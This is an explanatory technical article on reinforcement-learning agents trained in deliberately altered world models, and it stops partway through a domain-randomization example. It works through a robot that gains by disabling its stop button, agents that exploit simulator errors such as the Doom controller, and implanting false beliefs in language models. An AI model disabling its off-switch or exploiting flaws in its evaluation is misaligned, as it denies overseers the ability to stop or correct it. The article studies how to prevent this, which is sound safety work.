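# When policies optimized in deliberately altered world models stay safe in the real world

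## What is a deliberately altered world model, and what has to carry over to reality?

A deliberately altered world model is a description of an agent's surroundings that designers have made wrong on purpose, mostly for safety. The agent trains or plans with this description and then acts in the real world. If a robot's model leaves out the effect of its stop button, the robot has no reason within the model to keep people away from the button. If a drone has practised in a thousand simulators with different winds, it should have a better chance of staying in the air when the weather matches none of them. But the real button does stop the robot, and real wind differs from the simulated winds, so someone has to show that behaviour learned from the wrong description stays safe in the real world.

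### Agents, rewards and costs

The subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions scored by a number. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the field's standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. For every pair of state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, and training or planning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

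Later rewards often count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. On this interpretation, a designer who sets γ low for a robot that will run for years has already altered its model, because the model assumes the robot is likely to stop much earlier than it will.

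*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses "world model" to mean a decision process without its reward function. This definition is useful because it separates the reward function from the effects of actions. An altered world model changes those effects and keeps the reward function the same. It departs from the real dynamics, which are how the deployed agent's actions change its surroundings, including what overseers do to the agent.

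Safety is often measured separately from reward, using a safety cost for each unsafe event, such as a collision. The expected total cost must stay under a limit. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses the usual form: maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b, where π is the policy, J_r and J_c are its expected discounted totals of reward and cost, and b is the limit. Many safe-learning tasks, however, limit the undiscounted total cost over an episode, which can differ greatly from the discounted one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1,000 undiscounted and about 100 discounted, so a policy can meet the limit on one total and far exceed it on the other.

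Researchers draw causal diagrams to find out what an agent stands to gain from. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams with arrows that run from the agent's decision, through parts of the world, to its score. In one example, a system picks posts for a user and earns clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and a second path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks. The second path is worrying because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

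An agent has an incentive to influence something if doing so would raise the score it is optimized for. Everitt and colleagues define this precisely by imagining that the agent could choose its influence on the opinions separately from the other effects of its choice of posts. If that choice would change the expected score under every optimal policy, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive". They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision, through the thing being influenced, to the score. Removing every such path therefore removes the incentive, whatever numbers are attached to the diagram. The theorem covers only a single decision (picking a whole policy counts as one) and depends on someone drawing the arrows correctly. The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is.

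### A robot with a stop button

In a simple example, a robot has ten time steps and earns 1 for each step in which it works. If it starts working immediately, there is a probability of 1/2 that its overseers press a stop button after step 1, which stops it permanently. It can instead spend step 1 disabling the button, which earns 0 but lets it work uninterrupted for the remaining nine steps.

With the true model, working at once is worth 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5 and disabling the button is worth 9, so the best policy disables the button, even though the reward has no term for it.

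Now the designers change one fact in the model, so that pressing the button has no effect. Working at once is then worth 10 and disabling the button is still worth 9, so the best policy works and leaves the button alone. In reality this policy earns 5.5, which is 3.5 less than the 9 the robot could have earned by disabling the button. This 3.5 is the loss due to the safety property. It is different from the 4.5 by which the altered model overstates the robot's earnings (10 forecast, 5.5 received). The designers could correct the forecast on paper without losing anything, but they could not recover the 3.5 without giving up the button.

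Leaving the button alone for safety loses more value when the overseers press it more often. If they press it with probability p, working has a true expected value of 10 − 9p, so a robot with the true model disables the button whenever p is above 1/9. Above that threshold, leaving the button alone loses 9p − 1 in expected value.

A different alteration leads to the same behaviour. If the model ends the future after one step, working is worth 1 and disabling is worth 0. With two steps, working is worth 1.5 and disabling is worth 1. With three steps they tie at 2, and from four steps on the robot disables the button again. The alteration therefore guarantees that the robot keeps working only if the designers cut the future off after one or two steps.

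Leike and colleagues published a counterpart to this example, a small grid in which the agent has to pass a tile that freezes it in half of all episodes. A button elsewhere on the grid switches the freezing off. Reaching the goal adds 50 to the score, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which puts language-model agents into the same kind of grid, gives the direct route as 8 steps with a score of 42 if the agent isn't frozen, and the route via the button as 12 steps with a score of 38. A frozen agent scores about −100, so the direct route averages roughly ½ × 42 − ½ × 100 = −29, far below the button route's 38. In a model without the freezing, the direct route always scores 42 and is the better choice.

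In the worked example, the robot may see the button, but the designers have removed the consequence of pressing it from the world model. A cruder measure, hiding the button from the robot's sensors, does not work because the robot may infer from other observations that the button exists, as Riedl and Harrison explain in *Enter the Matrix* (2017).

### Wrong by accident and wrong on purpose

Every learned model is somewhat wrong. Murphy describes two common sources of error. The model may have to predict what happens in states for which nobody has collected data, or small errors may compound as an imagined run gets longer. The remedy is to gather more data and update the model. He presents this procedure as a two-player game in which the policy is trained to get the highest return in the model, while the model is trained to match the real dynamics as closely as possible along the policy's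 own path.

If a designer puts a deliberately altered model into that game, the second player will undo the alteration, because a missing stop button looks like any other mistake from the data alone. The designer therefore has to protect the alteration from the usual methods for improving models, while still using those methods to make the rest of the model accurate.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with two worlds. The agent acts and gathers data in the learning world. It computes its best action in the planning world, which its software rebuilds at each step from what it has learned. In an ordinary agent, the planning world projects the learning world as accurately as the agent's learning allows. In counterfactual planning, Holtman's name for his method, the designers deliberately make the planning world differ from the learning world, without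 limiting how accurate the learned part can become.

Designers alter a world model either to hide something the agent should not act on, as with the stop button, or to prepare the agent for conditions it may meet. Domain randomization prepares the agent by training one policy across many simulators whose physics or appearance varies at random. A pessimistic model does so by making uncertain actions look worse than anyone expects them to be. When something was hidden, tests should check that it makes no difference to the agent's behavior, even when the agent encounters it, whereas tests of preparation should check that the agent responds well to the new conditions.

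These purposes can also conflict. Suppose the overseers' real probability of pressing the button is 0.05. Working is then worth 9.55, more than the 9 from disabling the button, so the robot leaves it alone without any alteration to the world model. But suppose a cautious designer, unsure of the real probability, trains the robot with a pessimistic 0.2. The higher chance of being stopped lowers the value of working to 8.2, so the robot disables the button.

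Hiding an event from an agent's world model can have the same effect as changing its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "effective disbelief" for an agent that acts as if some event could never happen. They proved that such an agent behaves like one with the true model and a changed reward, which is a constant c whenever the event occurs and the normal reward otherwise. The proof requires that the agent cannot affect the event's probability. In the robot example, the event can be "the overseers decide to press", which has probability 1/2 whatever the robot does. Working is then worth c/2 + 5 and disabling is worth c/2 + 4.5, so working is worth more for every c.

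The result fails if the chosen event is instead "the robot gets stopped", which disabling prevents. Working then has an expected score of c/2 + 5, compared with 9 for disabling the button, so the robot still disables it if c is below 8. If c is above 10, being stopped scores higher than ten steps of work, and the robot would gain by provoking it. Designers usually want indifference, where the agent's expected score does not depend on what happens to a given variable, so the agent gains nothing by controlling it. A small mistake in specifying the variable can remove this indifference.

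### Where the alteration sits

An altered model may exist only as a simulator in which designers train a policy before deploying it without the simulator. Simulators are attractive because they can readily provide large amounts of practice. Murphy mentions an OpenAI robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for robots, addresses the strict version of the problem, in which the agent must learn a safe and effective policy only from simulated interactions and then meet its safety limits on the real machine. The alteration is no longer present once the robot leaves the simulator, so its effects can carry over only through what the policy has already learned.

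The deployed agent may instead keep the altered model and plan in it at every step. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this decision-time planning, as opposed to background planning, where the agent uses a model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the environment. Decision-time planning is slower, but it applies the alteration each time the agent chooses an action, and engineers can in principle inspect the model to check that the alteration is still there. Holtman's agents plan this way.

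In a large learned model such as a language model, the altered fact may not be stored in any one place. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines false facts that researchers implant by further training on synthetic documents, which are texts written as though the fact were true. Success depended mostly on whether the documents were consistent with each other and repeated the false fact directly, and much less on how credible they looked. The resulting belief is spread across the model's parameters, and researchers have to test for it by questioning the model. Implanted beliefs can also be shallow. One method in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) supplied the false facts through the prompt, and the models gave them up under several turns of push-back more readily than models trained on documents about each fact.

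### What has to carry over

"It transferred" can mean at least three things, and the robot with the button shows that they come apart.

When engineers speak of the sim-to-real gap, they usually mean the difference between a policy's task performance in simulation and in reality. By this measure the robot's policy transfers poorly, because it scores 10 in the altered model but only 5.5 in reality.

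A limit on safety cost is a separate requirement. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the expected cost to stay below the threshold under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. Suppose a sudden stop makes the robot drop its load, each drop costs 1, and the limit is 0.1. In the altered model nothing ever stops the robot, which protects the button but also leaves drops out of the safety calculation, so the expected cost of working is 0. In reality it is 0.5, five times the limit.

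The absence of an incentive does carry over in this example, since the robot leaves the real button alone. A cost limit would not have achieved this. Suppose the robot plans with the true model, disabling the button has a cost of 1, and the expected cost may be at most 0.1. The best policy then disables the button one time in ten, for an expected reward of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.85. It uses the whole allowance because the robot still has an incentive to disable the button, and the limit only restricts how often it does so.

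An agent's lack of incentive to interfere with the button also does not guarantee that the button stays usable. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition of an incentive, and a robot with nothing to gain from the button may still leave a crate on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out a stronger requirement, interruptibility, under which people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop. An altered model works inside that loop by changing what the agent stands to gain, and the two measures can back each other up.

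The alteration removes the incentive only from the model. In the real world, disabling the button would still earn the robot 3.5 more than working does. The policy that carries over does not act on that gain, but this holds only as long as nothing adjusts the policy according to what it actually earns.

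## How far can real outcomes differ from those in the altered model?

The robot with the stop button would have earned 10 in its altered model but earned 5.5 in reality. Both numbers are easy to work out by hand because the robot has only ten time steps and two options. For larger problems, researchers use the simulation lemma, a theorem that limits how far a policy's value (the expected discounted total of its rewards from a given state) can differ between two models of the same task.

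Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version of this result for an agent that explores an unknown environment. They assumed that every transition probability in the model was within a small tolerance of the true one, and this tolerance had to be smaller when there were more states. Later versions use total variation distance, so the result no longer depends on the number of states. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a real robot slips on 3% of its steps and the simulated robot on 2%, and the two otherwise behave alike, the distance is 0.01.

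### The simulation lemma, step by step

Suppose the real dynamics and the altered model give the same rewards, always between 0 and R. Suppose also that for every state and action, their next-state distributions differ by at most e in total variation. Write V(s) for the policy's real value from state s and W(s) for its value in the altered model. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state s′:

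V(s) = r(s) + γ E_real[V(s′)]

W(s) = r(s) + γ E_model[W(s′)]

E_real averages over the next states that can follow in reality, and E_model over those that can follow in the model. Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting γ E_real[W(s′)] then splits the difference into two parts:

W(s) − V(s) = γ (E_model[W(s′)] − E_real[W(s′)]) + γ E_real[W(s′) − V(s′)]

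The part in round brackets is the error from the current step, and the rest is the error from all later steps.

No value can exceed R/(1 − γ), which is the total from receiving R forever. Shifting a share e of the probability from some next states to others therefore changes the average of W by at most eR/(1 − γ), so the current step contributes at most γeR/(1 − γ). Let Δ be the largest difference between W and V at any state. The later steps contribute at most γΔ, which gives

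Δ ≤ γeR/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and so Δ ≤ γeR/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and e = 0.001, the values can differ by up to 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps here. It is squared in the bound because an error can occur at each of about 100 steps, and each error can affect about 100 steps of later reward. With γ = 0.9 and the same e, the values can differ by only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is 0.9% of the scale instead of 9.9%.

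The bound is somewhat too large. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion counts the same probability as going astray again and again, although a simulated run that has already parted from the real one cannot part from it a second time. They tracked the overlap between the two distributions of states instead, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − e per step, and obtained

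Δ ≤ R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

For the numbers above, this gives a bound of 9.0, the smallest possible. In the worst case, the real agent stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the modelled agent has probability e at each step of moving to a state with reward 0, so the error acts like extra discounting.

Neither bound is much use for a deliberate edit. Because e is the largest error at any state and action, a single edited state is enough to set it, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. Once the overseers press the button, the real robot is certain to stop and the modelled robot is certain to keep working, so e = 1. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the simulation lemma then allows a difference of 9,900 on a scale of 100. Lobel and Parr's bound allows 99, which guarantees only the reward of the first step.

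### Where an edit counts

An exact result comes from following the current-step error along a real run instead of replacing it with its worst case. Write g(s) for the part in round brackets above, the difference between what the model predicts after s and what really follows, both measured in the model's own values. Applying the same split at the next state, and at the one after that, gives

W(s₀) − V(s₀) = the average over real runs of γg(s₀) + γ²g(s₁) + γ³g(s₂) + …

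The gap between outcomes in the model and in reality equals a constant times the model's one-step error, averaged over the states that the deployed policy visits in reality. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that takes the visits from the model and the values from reality, and lecture slides by Jamieson write that version in one line of matrix algebra.

We can check this with the robot example. In half of all real runs, the overseers press the button. In the model, the robot then works for nine more steps and earns 9, but in reality it stops and earns nothing more. An error of 9 in half of the runs averages 4.5, which is the difference between the 10 it earns in the model and the 5.5 it earns in reality. A robot that disables the button can't be stopped by a press, so its error is zero and it earns 9 in both the model and reality.

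So an edit affects the gap between real and modelled outcomes only in states the deployed policy reaches, and only if it changes the modelled value of the next state. If a building simulator lacks a staircase, the omission causes no error when the robot never goes near it. It also causes no error if the robot does go there but the model assigns the same value to the simulated next state and the real one.

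The same method gives the loss from using the altered model's best policy, which Lobel and Parr split into three parts. For the robot, the forecast for the chosen policy is 4.5 too high. The model's forecast for that policy is 1 higher than its forecast for disabling the button, and this margin is subtracted from the loss. The forecast for disabling the button is exact, so the third part is zero. The loss is 4.5 − 1 + 0 = 3.5, as before.

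Nobody knows before deployment which states the policy will visit in the real world. A simulator can supply the visits for the mirror-image version, but that version needs the real values, which are also unknown. Accuracy on past data is only a partial substitute. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma that uses the model's error on data collected by an earlier policy, which is convenient because training minimizes that error. But this lemma is informative only if the new policy visits roughly the same states as the earlier one, and designers usually train a new policy because they want it to behave differently.

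### Errors in the safe direction

A safety limit needs less than a small gap. It needs the real cost to stay below the limit, so an error that makes the model look too dangerous does no harm to the guarantee. The exact form turns this into a condition that designers can work with. Let C(s) be the policy's expected future safety cost from state s in the altered model. Suppose that at every state the policy reaches in reality,

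modelled cost of this step + γ E_model[C(s′)] ≥ real cost of this step + γ E_real[C(s′)].

Then the policy's real expected cost is at most its modelled cost. This follows because the modelled total minus the real total equals the discounted sum, averaged over real runs, of the left side minus the right side, and no term in that sum is negative. The result doesn't depend on the size of the error, so an edit with e = 1 is acceptable if it never understates the immediate cost plus the expected future cost.

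Both sides of the condition use C, the model's estimate of future cost, so checking a step requires the real next states but not the real future cost. Designers can leave a margin by raising the simulated cost where simulators' predictions differ, as SPiDR does, or by using certified gap functions, which bound the distance between a simulator and a real system. Too large a margin reduces performance. In the extreme case, a model that treats every action as maximally dangerous satisfies the condition but rules out every action.

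The robot that drops its load when stopped violates the condition at the moment of the press, because its model leaves out the drop. Correcting the modelled cost again gives the robot a reason to disable the button. Suppose the designers keep the edit but assign the real expected cost, 0.5, to working while the button is active. Disabling the button has a cost of zero, so the best policy within the limit of 0.1 works normally one time in five and disables the button the other four times. Assigning 0.5 to both options would still satisfy the condition and would remove that reason, but then neither option would meet the limit. The designers would have to find a way to stop the robot without making it drop things, or accept a higher limit.

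### Pessimistic models

For rewards the condition is reversed, so the model must never overstate the immediate reward plus the expected future value. The policy then performs at least as well in the real world as in the model. Pessimistic models are designed to meet this condition.

The most direct way to limit how poor real outcomes can be is a robust decision process. The designers specify a set of possible models and look for the policy whose worst result across the set is best. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write this as the maximum over policies π of the minimum over models m of J(π, m), where J is the expected return. This guarantees that the real return is no lower than the worst return in the set, but only if the real dynamics are in the set.

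Most work of this kind belongs to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot test actions in the environment. Its model is reliable where the records are dense and close to guesswork elsewhere. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) adds a state called HALT, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives a penalty at every step. A detector labels a state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α. Every unknown pair leads to HALT.

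The MOReL paper proves that a policy's value in this pessimistic model exceeds its real value by at most 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the starting state. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the first term is 19.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. The bound comes from applying the simulation lemma only to the known region. The unknown region, where the model may be completely wrong, adds nothing to this overstatement, but it does add to how much the model can understate a policy's value. The understatement grows the sooner a policy reaches the unknown region, so MOReL may reject a good policy because the records do not cover it.

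The idea is older than offline learning. Kearns and Singh's exploration algorithm also sends every transition out of the known states to one absorbing state, which gives zero reward. Since they assume that real rewards are never negative, no policy can collect more reward in that model than in reality. They also use a second model with the same transition probabilities, but its absorbing state gives the maximum reward, so the best policy leaves the known states as fast as it can. Only the reward in the absorbing state determines whether the agent avoids unfamiliar situations or seeks them out.

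MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, uses a gradual penalty. It subtracts λu(s, a) from each reward, where u is an upper limit on the model's error at that state and action. Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its real return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a λ of 99 is enough for this guarantee, so the penalty is about 0.1 per step where u is 0.001. If u were 0.001 everywhere, the discounted penalties would add up to 9.9, the same as the simulation lemma's bound. But a policy is penalized only at states it visits in the model, and it may briefly cross a region where u is high if the reward beyond is large enough.

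The proofs assume a correct detector or a correct error limit, and in practice nobody has one. Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks on the same records and call a state-action pair unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. Yu and colleagues use the largest uncertainty estimate from any network in their ensemble, which they say has no theoretical guarantee. Networks trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake.

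Still, the methods worked well in tests on simulated walking robots. When Kidambi and colleagues planned in the learned model without safeguards, performance on three of four robots rose and then fell after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With the HALT state, performance rose almost steadily, and the value in the pessimistic model never went far above the real value. Yu and colleagues' penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets, though results often varied widely between training runs.

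More recent work keeps this construction but also questions how much pessimism is useful. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined runs at unreliable points and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a MOReL-style absorbing state that gives zero reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains how pessimism improves the guarantee. One badly overestimated option can mislead an agent that trusts its best guesses, so the agent's guarantee depends on the worst error across all options. Ranking options by a cautious lower limit makes the guarantee depend only on how uncertain the best option is.

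Ni and colleagues dropped the pessimism. Their agent trains on 100 plausible models, aims for the best average return across them, and adapts after deployment to what it observes. They give an example with two slot machines. In the records, one pays out half the time, and nobody has ever tried the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the familiar machine, while theirs briefly tries the new one and stays if it pays better. On 12 standard walking datasets their method averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, and it set new records on 7 of 33 datasets overall. Adding a strong penalty to their method lowered the 80.1 average to 57.4, but on one dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also replaces pessimism with a probability distribution over models.

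These scores measure task performance and are weak evidence about safety. An average over plausible models gives no lower limit on the real result, and the policy tries out the unfamiliar machine in the real world, where that machine might be a hospital ventilator. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. A designer who cannot risk failures in the true environment cannot tune a method that way.

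Even when the model has the right probability of a press, a HALT state can give the robot a reason to disable its button, as the cautious designer's inflated probability did earlier. Suppose the probability is 0.1, so that working is worth 9.1 and disabling the button is worth 9, but the records contain too few presses for the detector to label the pressed state as known. If HALT gives a reward of −1 for each of the nine remaining steps, working is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 9 = 8.2. The robot then disables the button, even though the guarantee on its earnings still holds.

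### Policies that exploit the model

Model errors matter more than they would if they fell at random, because training selects the policy with the highest value in the model. A policy can have a high value there because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The more policies the search compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model overestimates. Researchers call selecting such a policy model exploitation.

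The best-known example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained neural networks to predict what would come next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this learned version of the game.

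In some runs, the controller exploited the model by moving so that the simulated monsters never fired. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Neither trick is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had also given the controller access to the model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

They reduced the cheating by making the model more random. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how widely the model samples from its predicted futures. At low values the simulated game is almost deterministic, and at τ = 0.1 the monsters did not shoot. For each setting, they trained a controller in the model and then tested it in 100 runs of the real game.

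| Temperature τ | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player that moved at random survived for 210 steps on average, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random play. At the two highest temperatures, the model's scores are lower than the real ones, so for these controllers the extra randomness worked as a pessimistic model should, though nothing guaranteed that it would. Ha and Schmidhuber describe temperature as a setting to tune, and one can tell that 1.15 is better than 0.5 only from the scores in the real game.

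*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, calls a pair of models exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite order. It proves that if designers allow all policies, or even only all nearly optimal ones, every pair of models is exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the reversals may be tiny.

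By this definition, a successful stop-button edit is exploitable too. Under the real dynamics, disabling the button ranks above working, and the designers altered the model to reverse that order. A reversed ranking therefore doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. But an edit may also reverse rankings that the designers never thought about.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before two models may rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. With a model error of 0.001 and ε = 1, the limit is an effective horizon of about 33 steps. With an error of 1, as at an edited state, the limit is 1 + ε, or two steps. This is a worst case across all tasks, but it fits the earlier finding that cutting off the robot's future protects the button reliably only at one or two steps.

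Model exploitation affected the small networks of 2018 and remains a central concern in *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper. Current models for robots generate video of what would follow from a sequence of actions, and many of them predict success too often. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a robot arm that starts twice from the same situation. The original sequence of actions succeeds and a slightly changed one fails, but the model predicts something like success for both. This kind of error is dangerous for a safety limit because a policy can meet the limit in the model and violate it in the real world.

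Several groups therefore train their models on failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects failures by adding noise to a simulated robot's controls, moving objects at random, and saving the mistakes of partly trained policies, which tend to fail at the decisive moment of a task. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports a model that produced realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target, even after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to correct learned dynamics.

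A less optimistic model can still be inaccurate. In one test in *World Models Dream of Success*, a model that predicted fewer false successes also underestimated real ones. Such a model may be acceptable for a one-sided guarantee, but it is a poor guide to which actions are dangerous. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared generated runs with reference runs and found that models could match a policy's overall success rate fairly well but still get wrong which failures occurred and when. The models also often understated how much a change in the scene would affect success. A developer who checks only the success rate would miss both errors. Missing the first matters for safety because a safety cost usually depends on the kind of failure. A robot fails its task whether it stops short of a cup or knocks it over, but knocking it over would usually have the higher safety cost.

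## Does training across randomized simulators keep a policy safe?

A policy can reliably exploit a simulator's error only if the error is present throughout training. If the error changes from one run to the next, a policy that depends on it will sometimes fail, and training will favor policies that don't depend on it. Designers who know that their simulator is wrong rely on this when they randomize it to vary its errors.

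### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, worked out this idea for artificial evolution, in which a program tests many robot controllers and breeds new ones from the best. Evolution needs hundreds of thousands of these tests, and two other researchers had taken 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance on a real robot. Jakobi therefore wanted simulators that were fast and easy to build, and he accepted that they would be inaccurate.

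Jakobi divided a simulator into two parts. The base set contains the interactions between robot and world that the task needs, such as how a sensor responds to a nearby wall. The rest, which he calls implementation aspects, is there only because the program needs some value to run. He argued that a controller will work in reality if it is "base set exclusive", meaning it relies on nothing outside the base set, and "base set robust", meaning it tolerates the differences between the modeled base set and the real one. By "work" he means that the robot performs its task reliably, even if it moves differently from the simulated robot.

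Random variation enforces both conditions. The designer varies the implementation aspects so widely between trials that a controller that uses them can't do well on every trial. The designer also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong, because no reliable controller evolves if the base set varies too much.

The simulator has to vary between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and colleagues gave a simulator more noise than the real robot had, at the same level in every trial. The controllers evolved to use the noise and failed on the real robot.

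Jakobi's first test used a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. It had to drive down a corridor, remember on which side it had passed a light, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no T-junction. The simulated robot drove down one corridor, and then the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in some and random in others. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 cm and gave the wheels a different steering error in each trial.

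Evolution took about four hours and covered the equivalent of 17 months of driving. Jakobi then put a typical evolved controller on the real robot, which succeeded in all 60 trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

In the second test, a robot with a camera had to steer toward a white triangle and away from a white square while lamps flashed overhead. Controllers that had evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable in restricted lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator assumed only that a camera pixel showing the wall has a brightness from 0 to 13 and a pixel showing a shape has 14 or 15. The simulator changed how it generated values within those ranges from trial to trial. He reports that the resulting controllers were extremely robust on the real robot.

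Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, extended the idea to an eight-legged robot. An accurate simulator would have to model leg collisions and the belly dragging along the ground. Jakobi left these out because a robot that walks well never encounters them, and his scoring penalized dragging and instability. This is a practical example of the earlier result that an omission matters only in states the deployed policy reaches. The controllers walked and avoided obstacles on the real robot without needing random variation in the simulator, though Jakobi gave no measurements of the real runs.

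Jakobi's conditions match the two reasons for altering a world model. A base-set-exclusive controller ignores what the designer wants to hide, and a base-set-robust one is prepared for conditions it may meet. But Jakobi hides features by randomizing them, which works for cues and not for consequences. A controller gains nothing by watching a warning lamp that lights up at random, because the lamp carries no information. When somebody presses a stop button that works at random, however, the robot still loses something on average.

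Take the robot with ten time steps again, whose overseers press the button with probability 1/2. Suppose the button works in only half of the simulators. Starting work immediately is then worth 10 − ½ × 4.5 = 7.75 on average and disabling the button first is worth 9, so the robot disables it. If the button works in only 20% of the simulators, starting work immediately is worth 9.1, so the robot leaves the button alone. Randomization reduces the incentive to disable the button but doesn't remove it, and whether the robot does so depends on a percentage that the designer happened to choose.

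### Domain randomization

Domain randomization applies the same approach to reinforcement learning. Designers list the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as mass, friction and motor strength, and choose a range for each. At the start of a practice episode, the program draws a value for every parameter and runs the policy in the resulting simulator. Training then adjusts the policy to raise its average score across all the draws. If ξ stands for one set of drawn values, the earlier problem of maximizing reward under a cost limit b becomes

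maximize E_ξ[J_r(π, ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_c(π, ξ)] ≤ b,

where E_ξ is the average over draws, and the totals J_r and J_c now depend on the simulator as well as the policy.

The method spread through robotics in the late 2010s. Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a flying robot without real images, Tobin and colleagues (2017) transferred neural networks from simulation to the real world, and Peng and colleagues (2018) randomized a robot's simulated dynamics. OpenAI used the method for its robot hand. Engineers have since applied it to four-legged robots on rough ground and to the control of plasma in fusion experiments. *SPiDR* describes it as the standard tool for moving a policy from simulation to reality.

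Jakobi also averaged scores over several trials, but he was looking for controllers that did well on all of them. Domain randomization only requires a good average, and this difference matters for safety.

### Why a safe average is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot may have at most 0.1 expected collisions per trip. Its designers train it in ten equally likely simulators with different floors. It averages 0.02 collisions per trip on nine of the floors and 0.6 on the tenth, which is wet. The overall average is (9 × 0.02 + 0.6)/10 = 0.078, so the policy meets the limit in training. If the real floor behaves like the wet one, the robot will average six times the limit.

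The average does limit how common such cases are, because costs can't be negative. A policy with an average cost of 0.1 can have a cost of 0.2 or more in at most half of the simulators, and of 1 or more in at most a tenth of them. These limits would reassure the owner of a thousand robots if their floors varied just as the simulated ones did, but they give little assurance about a single robot that works on one floor for years.

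Designers could impose the limit in every simulator separately. But this also fails if all the simulators are wrong in the same direction, as an example from the SPiDR researchers shows. A robot chooses between two routes at the start. Either route may lead to a busy area, where the robot earns 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a quiet area with no reward and no cost. The probabilities of ending up in the busy area are:

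| | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Route B | 0.50 | 0.55 |

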